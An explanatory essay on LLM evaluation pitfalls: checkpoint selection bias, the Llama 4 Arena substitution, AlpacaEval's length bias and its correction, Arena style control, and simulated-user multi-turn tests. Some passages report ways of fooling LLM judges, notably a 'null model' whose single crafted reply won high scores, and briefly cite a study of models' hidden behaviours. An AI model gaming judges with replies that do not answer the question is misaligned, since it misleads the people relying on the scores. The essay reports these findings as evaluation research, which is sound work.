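Suppose a developer has six checkpoints, one from each of epochs 5 to 10, and each would pass 50% of all possible prompts. The developer marks each checkpoint's answers to 50 prompts as pass or fail, so every score has a standard error of 7.1 points. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. If the errors are independent, the highest of six scores is on average 1.27 standard errors above the true pass rate, which is 9 points here and gives a score of 59%.

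The table gives this overstatement, or selection bias, for other numbers of checkpoints and prompts.

| Equally good checkpoints | 50 prompts | 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 6 | 9.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 10.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 13.2 points | 5.4 points |

Checkpoints from one run answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their errors are correlated. The shared error raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest. If the correlation is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It falls from 9 points to 6.3 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 4.0 with 0.8.

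Checkpoints also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score yields some improvement, on average, even though part of its lead is luck. Suppose the true pass rates of the six checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent. On 50 prompts, the winner will on average score 9.3 points above the mean of the six but will be only 0.7 points better. On 300 prompts, it will score 4.5 points above the mean and be 1.4 points better. With a larger development set, the winning score is less inflated and the chosen checkpoint is better on average.

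Testing the selected checkpoint on new prompts removes the bias, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. LIMA's results on 300 new prompts are therefore not inflated by any luck its checkpoint had on the 50 used to select it.

An evaluator with too few prompts to set some aside for choosing a checkpoint can split one set repeatedly. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a study of getting models to report their own hidden behaviours, split its evaluation prompts in half 200 times, each time picking the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The scores on the unseen halves matched the reported scores, so selection had not inflated the results. Bias can be this small when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest. In six of the seven settings, the reported checkpoint was also the one picked most often. In the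 seventh, the study kept an earlier checkpoint because its self-reports covered more, even though a later one was picked in 156 of the 200 splits.

Fresh prompts don't guarantee a fair comparison, though. Zhou and colleagues trained one of LIMA's rivals, a version of Alpaca, from the same 65-billion-weight base model, but they don't mention hand-picking a checkpoint for it. If reading the 50 sets of answers led them to a better version of LIMA, part of its lead over Alpaca may come from the choice of checkpoint rather than the 1,000 examples. The makers of the commercial rivals, by contrast, had presumably chosen among many versions too, and Zhou and colleagues point out that these models may have learned from millions of real user prompts.

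### How much scores vary between checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measured how much benchmark scores vary near the end of training. For models with one billion weights, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. A developer who reported the best of the 30 instead of the last could gain most of a point, probably with little real improvement in the model.

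They also trained 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training data. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, so a developer can estimate the noise from one run. Error bars based on the number of questions don't include this noise. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, had small error bars of this kind, but its scores still varied widely from one checkpoint to the next.

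Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints rather than relying on one. When they did this for both the small and the large models, the small models' scores ranked 71.3% of pairs correctly on the average of 30 benchmarks, up from 68.9%.

Scores vary even when the checkpoint stays the same. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert reports figures from the development of the open model Olmo 3, based on three runs of each test on 14 models. The standard deviation between runs was 0.22 points on MMLU and 0.25 on a mathematics benchmark, but 1.48 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. With a standard deviation of 1.48 points, the highest-scoring of six equally good checkpoints would score about 1.9 points lower on a rerun, on average. Lambert's rule of thumb is to treat a one-point gap between two companies' announced scores as noise.

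Chang and colleagues raise doubts about whether choosing a checkpoint helps, even though the best checkpoint in a typical run scored 3.5 points above the worst. They picked checkpoints using one set of questions and tested them on another. In 60 runs on mathematics, with about 310 questions to choose on, picking the checkpoint with the most correct answers gave scores 0.71 points higher than picking by loss, but only 0.01 points higher than keeping the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 questions to choose on, the gain over the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, and the interval again included zero.

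Small selection sets did worse. Checkpoints chosen with 32 questions scored 0.32 points lower in mathematics and 0.87 lower in commonsense than those chosen with the full set. They were therefore, on average, about 0.3 and 0.8 points worse than the last checkpoint, which could have been used without any selection.

LIMA's researchers had only 50 prompts for choosing a checkpoint. LIMA doesn't report how the last checkpoint would have done on the 300 test prompts, so its results don't show whether their choice helped. It may have, because chat answers can vary in more ways than answers to a mathematics problem, and a person learns more from reading 50 of them than from 50 pass-or-fail scores.

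### How open model teams choose

According to Lambert, developers use benchmark scores to make most training decisions, including which checkpoint to release. He says laboratories try to improve their scores on about 50 priority tests, then publish a selection of results. Outsiders can't tell which of the published tests guided those decisions and which were held out.

Some teams describe how they chose a checkpoint. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of Japanese models that were being trained to handle longer texts. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 million tokens and scored each one on Phonebook, which measures how well a model finds a specific item in a long text, and on a test of general Japanese writing. They chose the checkpoint with the best balance between the two scores rather than the one with the highest Phonebook score, because a gain on Phonebook could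 have come at the expense of general ability. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the chosen checkpoint's scores on both tests would still carry some selection bias.

With open models, outsiders can sometimes identify which checkpoint the developer chose to release. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the files of Ai2's OLMo 2 models with Ai2's published training checkpoints. The released 1-billion-parameter chat model was identical to step 2,000 of its final training stage, and the 13-billion-parameter model was identical to step 360. But for an earlier stage of training, the main release of the smaller model didn't match the checkpoint identified in the documentation.

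Choosing a checkpoint by score can't fix a fault that every checkpoint shares, and the tests may not reveal it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a small open model with three billion weights. It warns that developers who rely on noisy measurements "risk chasing noise". The team also had a problem that noise didn't cause. As Dobson retells it in *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, automated tests showed that the model followed instructions well, but when the team chatted with it, it ignored the system prompt, the text before the user's first message in which a developer tells the model how to behave.

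The cause was a bug that deleted custom system prompts from the training examples, so the model had never learned to follow them. jianyuh (2025), in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, likewise credits vibe-testing with finding a failure that the standard metrics missed. A test that puts all its instructions in the user's message can't detect this fault, however many questions it has. A few conversations were enough to reveal it because it was consistent and obvious to anyone who tried a system prompt.

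### Llama 4 on Arena

Meta announced two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) supported its claim that Maverick was good value with a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena, and attributed the score in the same sentence to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

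People who tried the released Maverick soon noticed that it behaved very differently from the one on Arena. The Arena version wrote longer, livelier answers full of emoji, while the released one was more concise. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that the two were different models, and criticised Meta for not releasing the one behind its main result.

In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a custom model optimised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable Maverick to the site. The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable model ranked 32nd by 12 April.

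The fall of 30 places may be less serious than it sounds. The Decoder noted that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal, so a moderate drop in rating can move a model down many places. The released model did better on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, ranking 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two lists cover different models, so their ranks aren't directly comparable, but the released Maverick seems to have been stronger on benchmark tasks than at pleasing voters.

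A journalist who read the published comparisons for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* found Llama 4's answers wordy and frequently incorrect, and was baffled that users so often preferred them. One person's reading doesn't establish an error rate, but it fits the finding of Gudibande and colleagues that crowd workers miss mistakes in confident, well-organised text.

A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the entry as a chat-optimised version that also did well on Arena. The news report that quotes her, preserved in the AI Incident Database, notes that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark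 questions.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can use a different variant for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions. The reported scores would then not describe any single model.

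The score of 1417 was therefore misleading mainly because people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that earned it. Luck was a smaller concern, since voters did like the experimental version and would probably have rated it about as highly in a fresh round. The episode also affected how people received Meta's later claims. When Meta launched its next model, Muse Spark, a year later, Fortune (2026) made its praise conditional on independent experts confirming the benchmark results.

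### Private variants and The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many versions. They collected about 5,800 comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their makers. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images, for a total of 43. Arena's published reply disputes many of the paper's claims but not this count.

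Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say their experience with the site led them to start the study.

The paper's main objection is that publishing only the best of many private scores introduces the same selection bias as choosing among checkpoints. Its estimates of the resulting gain are inconsistent. A summary of its simulation gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't come from the same assumptions.

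Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on the spread of the variants' scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis found that picking the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points. The standard error formula gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14. The best of 27 would gain about 13 points with 3,000 votes each and 22 with 1,000. Ties reduce these gains somewhat.

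Luck on this scale probably explains little of Llama 4's second place. It can still determine the order of the best models, since only 7 points separated the top two in November 2026.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the difference was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because selection bias comes from ordinary noise and a company allowed to publish only the 1069 would have gained from it.

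In a second test, they submitted two versions of a larger model that Cohere had considered about equally good. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than the combined margin of error of about 34, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

Arena also argues that finding the best variant is a legitimate use of the site, and that new votes soon correct a lucky score. Both points have some merit. If a company releases the variant that voters really preferred, users get a model that people like better. And if Arena pools old votes with new ones, another 3,000 votes halve the selection bias of a model that had 3,000 before its release. But new votes can't correct for a model that a company has tuned to voters' tastes, because the new voters share those tastes.

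Private testing also gives companies data to tune with. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the value of Arena data by training a model on mixtures with and without it. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the model had mainly adapted to Arena's style of prompt. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have fared with human voters.

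### Arena's rules since Llama 4

Singh and colleagues asked Arena for five changes: publish every score, including those of private variants; limit the number of variants per company, for example to three at once; retire open and closed models at equal rates; show models to voters more evenly; and list every model removed from the site. They had found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

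LMArena (2025) revised its policy that May. It promised to list retired models publicly and stated that any company could test multiple variants before release. If a company had tested more than 10 at once, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

By April 2026 Arena had extended this to any model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, although it no longer gave a fixed number of votes. It had also added a rule aimed at substitutions like Meta's. A company that offers a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's policy, keeps these conditions.

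Arena has not adopted the two proposals that deal most directly with selection. Companies can still test as many variants as the site has room for and still receive the results privately. A reader who sees a new model at the top of the ranking can't find out whether it was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

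## AlpacaEval: a judge that rewarded longer answers

The version of Llama 4 on Arena won votes with long, lively answers, and LLM judges can favour such answers too. AlpacaEval, a benchmark launched in May 2023, became a popular way to compare chat models without paying for human votes. Its judge favoured longer answers, so a developer could raise a model's score just by telling it to write more. In 2024 the benchmark's developers added a correction for length.

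### One win rate from 805 prompts

*AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests a model on 805 single-turn instructions taken from several existing sets, including the Vicuna, Koala and Open Assistant prompts. The model and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction. A judge compares the two answers, shown in random order, and the model's score is its win rate against the baseline.

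The first version used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. Its judge gives a probability instead of a plain choice, so a 70% preference for the model counts as 0.7 of a win. A run takes less than three minutes and costs under $10. The margin of error is at most about 3.5 points.

On the first version's leaderboard, ChatGPT beat the baseline 86.1% of the time, and Guanaco-65B beat it 71.8% of the time. Under the rating formula, those win rates imply that Guanaco would win only about 29% of comparisons with ChatGPT. But GPT-4 had scored the two models almost equally on the 80 Vicuna prompts.

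To check their judge, the developers had four crowd workers compare each of about 650 pairs of answers. The table shows how often different raters agreed with the majority, and how often they chose the longer answer when the lengths clearly differed.

| Rater | Agreement with majority | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2% | 68% |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | 64% |
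| GPT-4 with LMSYS's Vicuna prompt | 65.3% | 74% |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% | 100% |

The rule in the last row considers only length, yet its lead over the 50% expected from guessing was more than three quarters of a crowd worker's. Agreement with these workers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess the content of the answers. The developers did not correct for length bias at first because people shared it. The *AlpacaEval* documentation now suggests that people's bias may come from how the developers collected the human judgments, since crowd workers often favoured style over factual accuracy.

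### Asking the same model for more detail

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much changing a prompt's wording could change a model's score. They ran each model once with its normal prompt, once with an instruction to give as much detail as possible, and once with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information.

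| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers are the baseline, so they score 50% by definition. Its detailed answers beat those normal answers 64.3% of the time, and its concise ones only 22.9%. The difference is about 313 rating points on Arena's scale, even though the model is the same. Claude 2.1 normally ranked last of these four, but one added sentence would have put it ahead of Mixtral and the older GPT-4.

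Some of the difference may be deserved, because a model told to be brief can leave out information a reader would want. But a developer who sees a score rise from 16% to 24% would normally conclude that the model had improved.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the two answers to every prompt were equally long. They estimated it with a logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the total into a probability:

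P(judge prefers the model) = logistic((θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The subscripts m and b stand for the model and the baseline, and x for the instruction. The sum has three parts:

- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is how much better or worse the model is than the baseline in general.
- The length term depends on Δ, the length of the model's answer minus the baseline's, divided by s, the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so each further paragraph matters less. The number φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
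- The instruction term allows for difficulty. γₓ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

The researchers first estimated the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. They kept those values fixed and fitted the other numbers separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. They then set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions:

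length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic((θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8, and the test has only two prompts. On the first, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. On the second, it is half a standard deviation longer, so the length term is 0.37.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
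|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Length term | +0.61 | +0.37 |
| Instruction term | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 62% | 37% |
| Chance with the length term removed | 48% | 29% |

The model's win rate falls from about 50% to 38%. It had looked as good as the baseline only because it wrote more.

On the real benchmark, the correction cut the relative variation between the three prompt wordings from 25% to 10%. The next table shows the change in rating points from concise to detailed answers, calculated from the published win rates.

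| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 313 | 68 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 125 | 2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 186 | 107 |
| Claude 2.1 | 201 | 116 |

The correction removed almost all of the effect for Mixtral but less than half of it for Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1's corrected score still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3% depending on the prompt's wording, a larger gap than many real differences between models.

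Correcting for length changed the leaderboard a lot. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. An open model from the company Snorkel, which wrote longer answers than the baseline, fell eight. Its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus's rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, putting Claude ahead. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

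The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak answers to a few characters, and the regression would then attribute their losses to length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

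Length control also leaves other biases in place. Mistral Large's answers got a win rate of 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was, and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order.

### Agreement with Arena

The main evidence for the corrected score is that it ranks models much as Arena does. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. A model's positions on the two lists typically differ by about four places at a correlation of 0.94 and about two at 0.98.

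Dubois and colleagues call the rise significant, but their test gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also compared several corrections and adopted the one that correlated best with Arena. The other two they reported reached correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, so some of the advantage could be selection bias.

Correcting AlpacaEval's scores for length brought its ranking closer to Arena's, although Arena did not adjust its own ratings for length at the time. If voters and the judge had favored long answers equally, correcting only the judge's scores should have made the two rankings less alike. The closer match suggests that the judge favored length more than voters did, or that some developers had tuned their models to the judge.

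A high correlation with Arena's ranking is only weak evidence that a benchmark's scores are valid. The uncorrected benchmark already had a correlation of 0.94, even though one sentence in the prompt could raise GPT-4 Turbo's score from 22.9% to 64.3%. When models differ widely in quality, many things correlate with their ranking. A list of models sorted by training cost, without reading any of their answers, would probably match Arena's ranking fairly well too.

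*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Null models also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had originally scored 8.99, and 83.0 on Arena-Hard. The researchers crafted the replies without access to the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping the test sets secret would not have prevented these scores.

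Anyone who read a few of these replies would have noticed the problem. The correlation of 0.98 didn't reveal it because it was calculated from ordinary models, whose replies were attempts to answer the question. Among such models, the features a judge rewards usually go along with quality, but a developer who optimises for the judge can raise a model's score without improving its answers. This can happen without deliberate cheating, since choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also favours those with the features the judge rewards.

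### Arena's own correction for style

Agreement with Arena is also only as meaningful as Arena's votes. Dubois and colleagues called those votes a "silver standard" and acknowledged that internet users may focus on surface features. Singh and colleagues warned that companies can tune their models to Arena.

In August 2024 Arena's operators introduced their own correction, called style control. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) explains that they added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. They divided each difference by the total for both answers, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The calculation estimates the features' effects along with the chat models' ratings, so the ratings no longer include those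 effects.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If LMSYS scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That advantage equals 43 rating points, several times the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

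| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up 14 places apart. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient. When length is left out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Controlling for formatting alone therefore probably also removes some of the effect of length.

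In April 2025, two weeks after the dispute over Llama 4, Arena tested a version of its ranking that also controlled for emoji and emotional tone, which a Gemini model classified. Under the new controls, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

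Arena later applied the same method to other biases. In March 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias. But one correction doesn't suit every task. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects on its search leaderboard and went back to uncorrected ratings there by default. By April 2026 it was publishing its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

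Other voting sites have the same issue. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also measures how style affects users' preferences and controls for style in its rankings.

Since July 2026, Arena has also offered AutoEvals. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, these rank models using reward models (programs trained to predict which answer people will prefer) based on millions of its users' preferences. If AutoEvals agree with Arena's votes, that mostly shows that the training worked, and it can't show that the votes were right.

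### When length is part of quality

Style control and length control both rely on observational data, in which longer answers may also be better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works through the steps writes more and is more likely to be correct. A regression that uses only the length and the verdict can attribute part of that advantage to length and remove it from the model's score.

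The same problem makes the corrected AlpacaEval results hard to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored only 41.9% after the correction. Either the regression failed to remove all the length bias, or the concise answers left out something useful, and we can't tell which from the win rates. Dubois and colleagues state that their method assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long, which a user who has asked for a thorough explanation may not want.

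*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) splits a win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In controlled experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass. The paper proposes AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. This avoids having to predict the verdicts at equal length, but it still removes the credit a model might deserve for giving more information.

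A better test is to change the length and the content separately. MT-Bench's padded lists were a crude version of this. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer contained filler, and in the other, the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off. Three of the five judges, including Llama, preferred the padded answers, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12. When one answer was cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. So a judge can reward completeness without rewarding padding, but evaluators have to test each judge to find out whether it does.

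### Length and style in current judges

AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a page by the vendor Klu, its last official leaderboard dates from December 2024 and includes none of the leading models of 2026. Newer judges seem less biased toward length alone. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or grading instructions.

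A judge that is less biased towards length may still not put accuracy first. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with more concrete measures of whether training had improved a model, and found no correlation.

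Judges that look at images have a similar weakness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that they tend to choose the more informative answer even when it is wrong. On one existing benchmark, the correct answer was the less informative one in 32% of pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance. Always picking the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would score 68% on the original benchmark and 50% on the rebalanced one.

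## Judging whole conversations with simulated users

AlpacaEval's judge compares two models' answers to a single prompt. Many conversations are longer, and a model can answer the first question well but later forget a restriction the user mentioned or give in as soon as the user objects. Testing for these failures requires a full conversation with the model. Hiring people to hold these conversations is slow and expensive, so many tests use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the human.

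### How a conversation test works

The evaluator writes a scenario that gives the user a goal and some facts. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the user wants to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A person or a simulated user plays this customer and exchanges messages with the model until the task is finished or the conversation reaches the turn limit. A judge then grades the transcript against a rubric. The flight example comes from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents that instead uses a program to check whether the booking database ended up in the right state.

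Errors can enter at every step:

- The scenario may be unrealistic or leave out a fact that the task requires.
- The user may misstate a fact, volunteer too much, or be more patient than a real customer.
- The model's replies vary from run to run, as they do with single prompts.
- The judge may overlook a detail in a long transcript, besides having the usual biases of LLM judges.

These errors compound because every message becomes part of the input for the next. If 5% of turns introduce an error and neither side corrects it, about 40% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will contain one.

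Two models given the same scenario also end up in different conversations. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant, and one model asks about allergies while the other recommends three places straight away. The user answers the first model's question but asks the second for cheaper options, so the models are then responding to different requests. This weakens the advantage of a paired comparison, which depends on the same scenarios being hard for both models. If the correlation between the models' scores falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the variance of the difference rises by 60%, and the evaluator needs 60% more scenarios for the same precision.

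### The same task in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested whether models that do well when given a complete instruction also do well when the user reveals it gradually. According to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the paper won a best paper award at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One arithmetic problem says that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, that 2 melt every 15 minutes, and that he wants 60. The split version begins by asking only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, then supplies the other facts, at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. Software scored each answer the model attempted, and the conversation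 ended when an answer was correct or the facts ran out. A model could therefore get several attempts at the split version but only one at the full instruction.

The tasks were writing Python code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

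On average, the models' scores were 39% lower in conversation than with the full instruction. The models kept 95% of their original scores when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi separated ability from consistency by comparing repeated runs of the same instruction. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% in conversation, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart, so an evaluator who runs each scenario once could easily judge a model better because of a lucky run. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points on full instructions, but it stayed around 30 in conversation.

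The researchers found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early, and then relied on it even after new facts had made it wrong. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 in conversation. Adding a final message that restated everything the user had said raised the conversation score only to 76.6. The model then had all the information in one place, so its earlier replies were probably still hurting its performance.

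The two formats rank the models similarly overall, but less so on the tool-calling task. For the 13 models that attempted all six tasks, the rank correlation between average scores in the two formats is about 0.95. On the tool-calling task, it is only 0.54 across all 15 models. The table shows five models' results on that task.

| Model | Full instruction | Split over several turns |
|---|---|---|
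| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 45.5 |

The first four models are nearly tied on full instructions, so some change in their order in conversation is unsurprising. But Llama 3.1 8B, by far the smallest open model in the table, trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 15 points on full instructions and beat it by 9 in conversation. A developer who looks only at single-turn scores could pick the wrong model for a tool-calling assistant.

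One objection is that real users rarely reveal a task one fact at a time. Laban and Hayashi acknowledge this, but in a smaller experiment on 31 instructions, they found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when an instruction was split into just two parts. They also read several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5% of them. The errors hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of the conversations.

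Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation and attribute the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability. Their account is plausible, since nobody told the models that more facts were coming, and users often want an early answer. The distinction matters less when choosing between two chat models, because users will be worse off with the model that misunderstands them more often, whatever the cause.

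### Follow-ups on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least in conversation, 13.7 points on a 100-point scale. Grok 4.5, which had the highest score on full instructions, lost 16.4, and the other three lost between 19.3 and 22.4.

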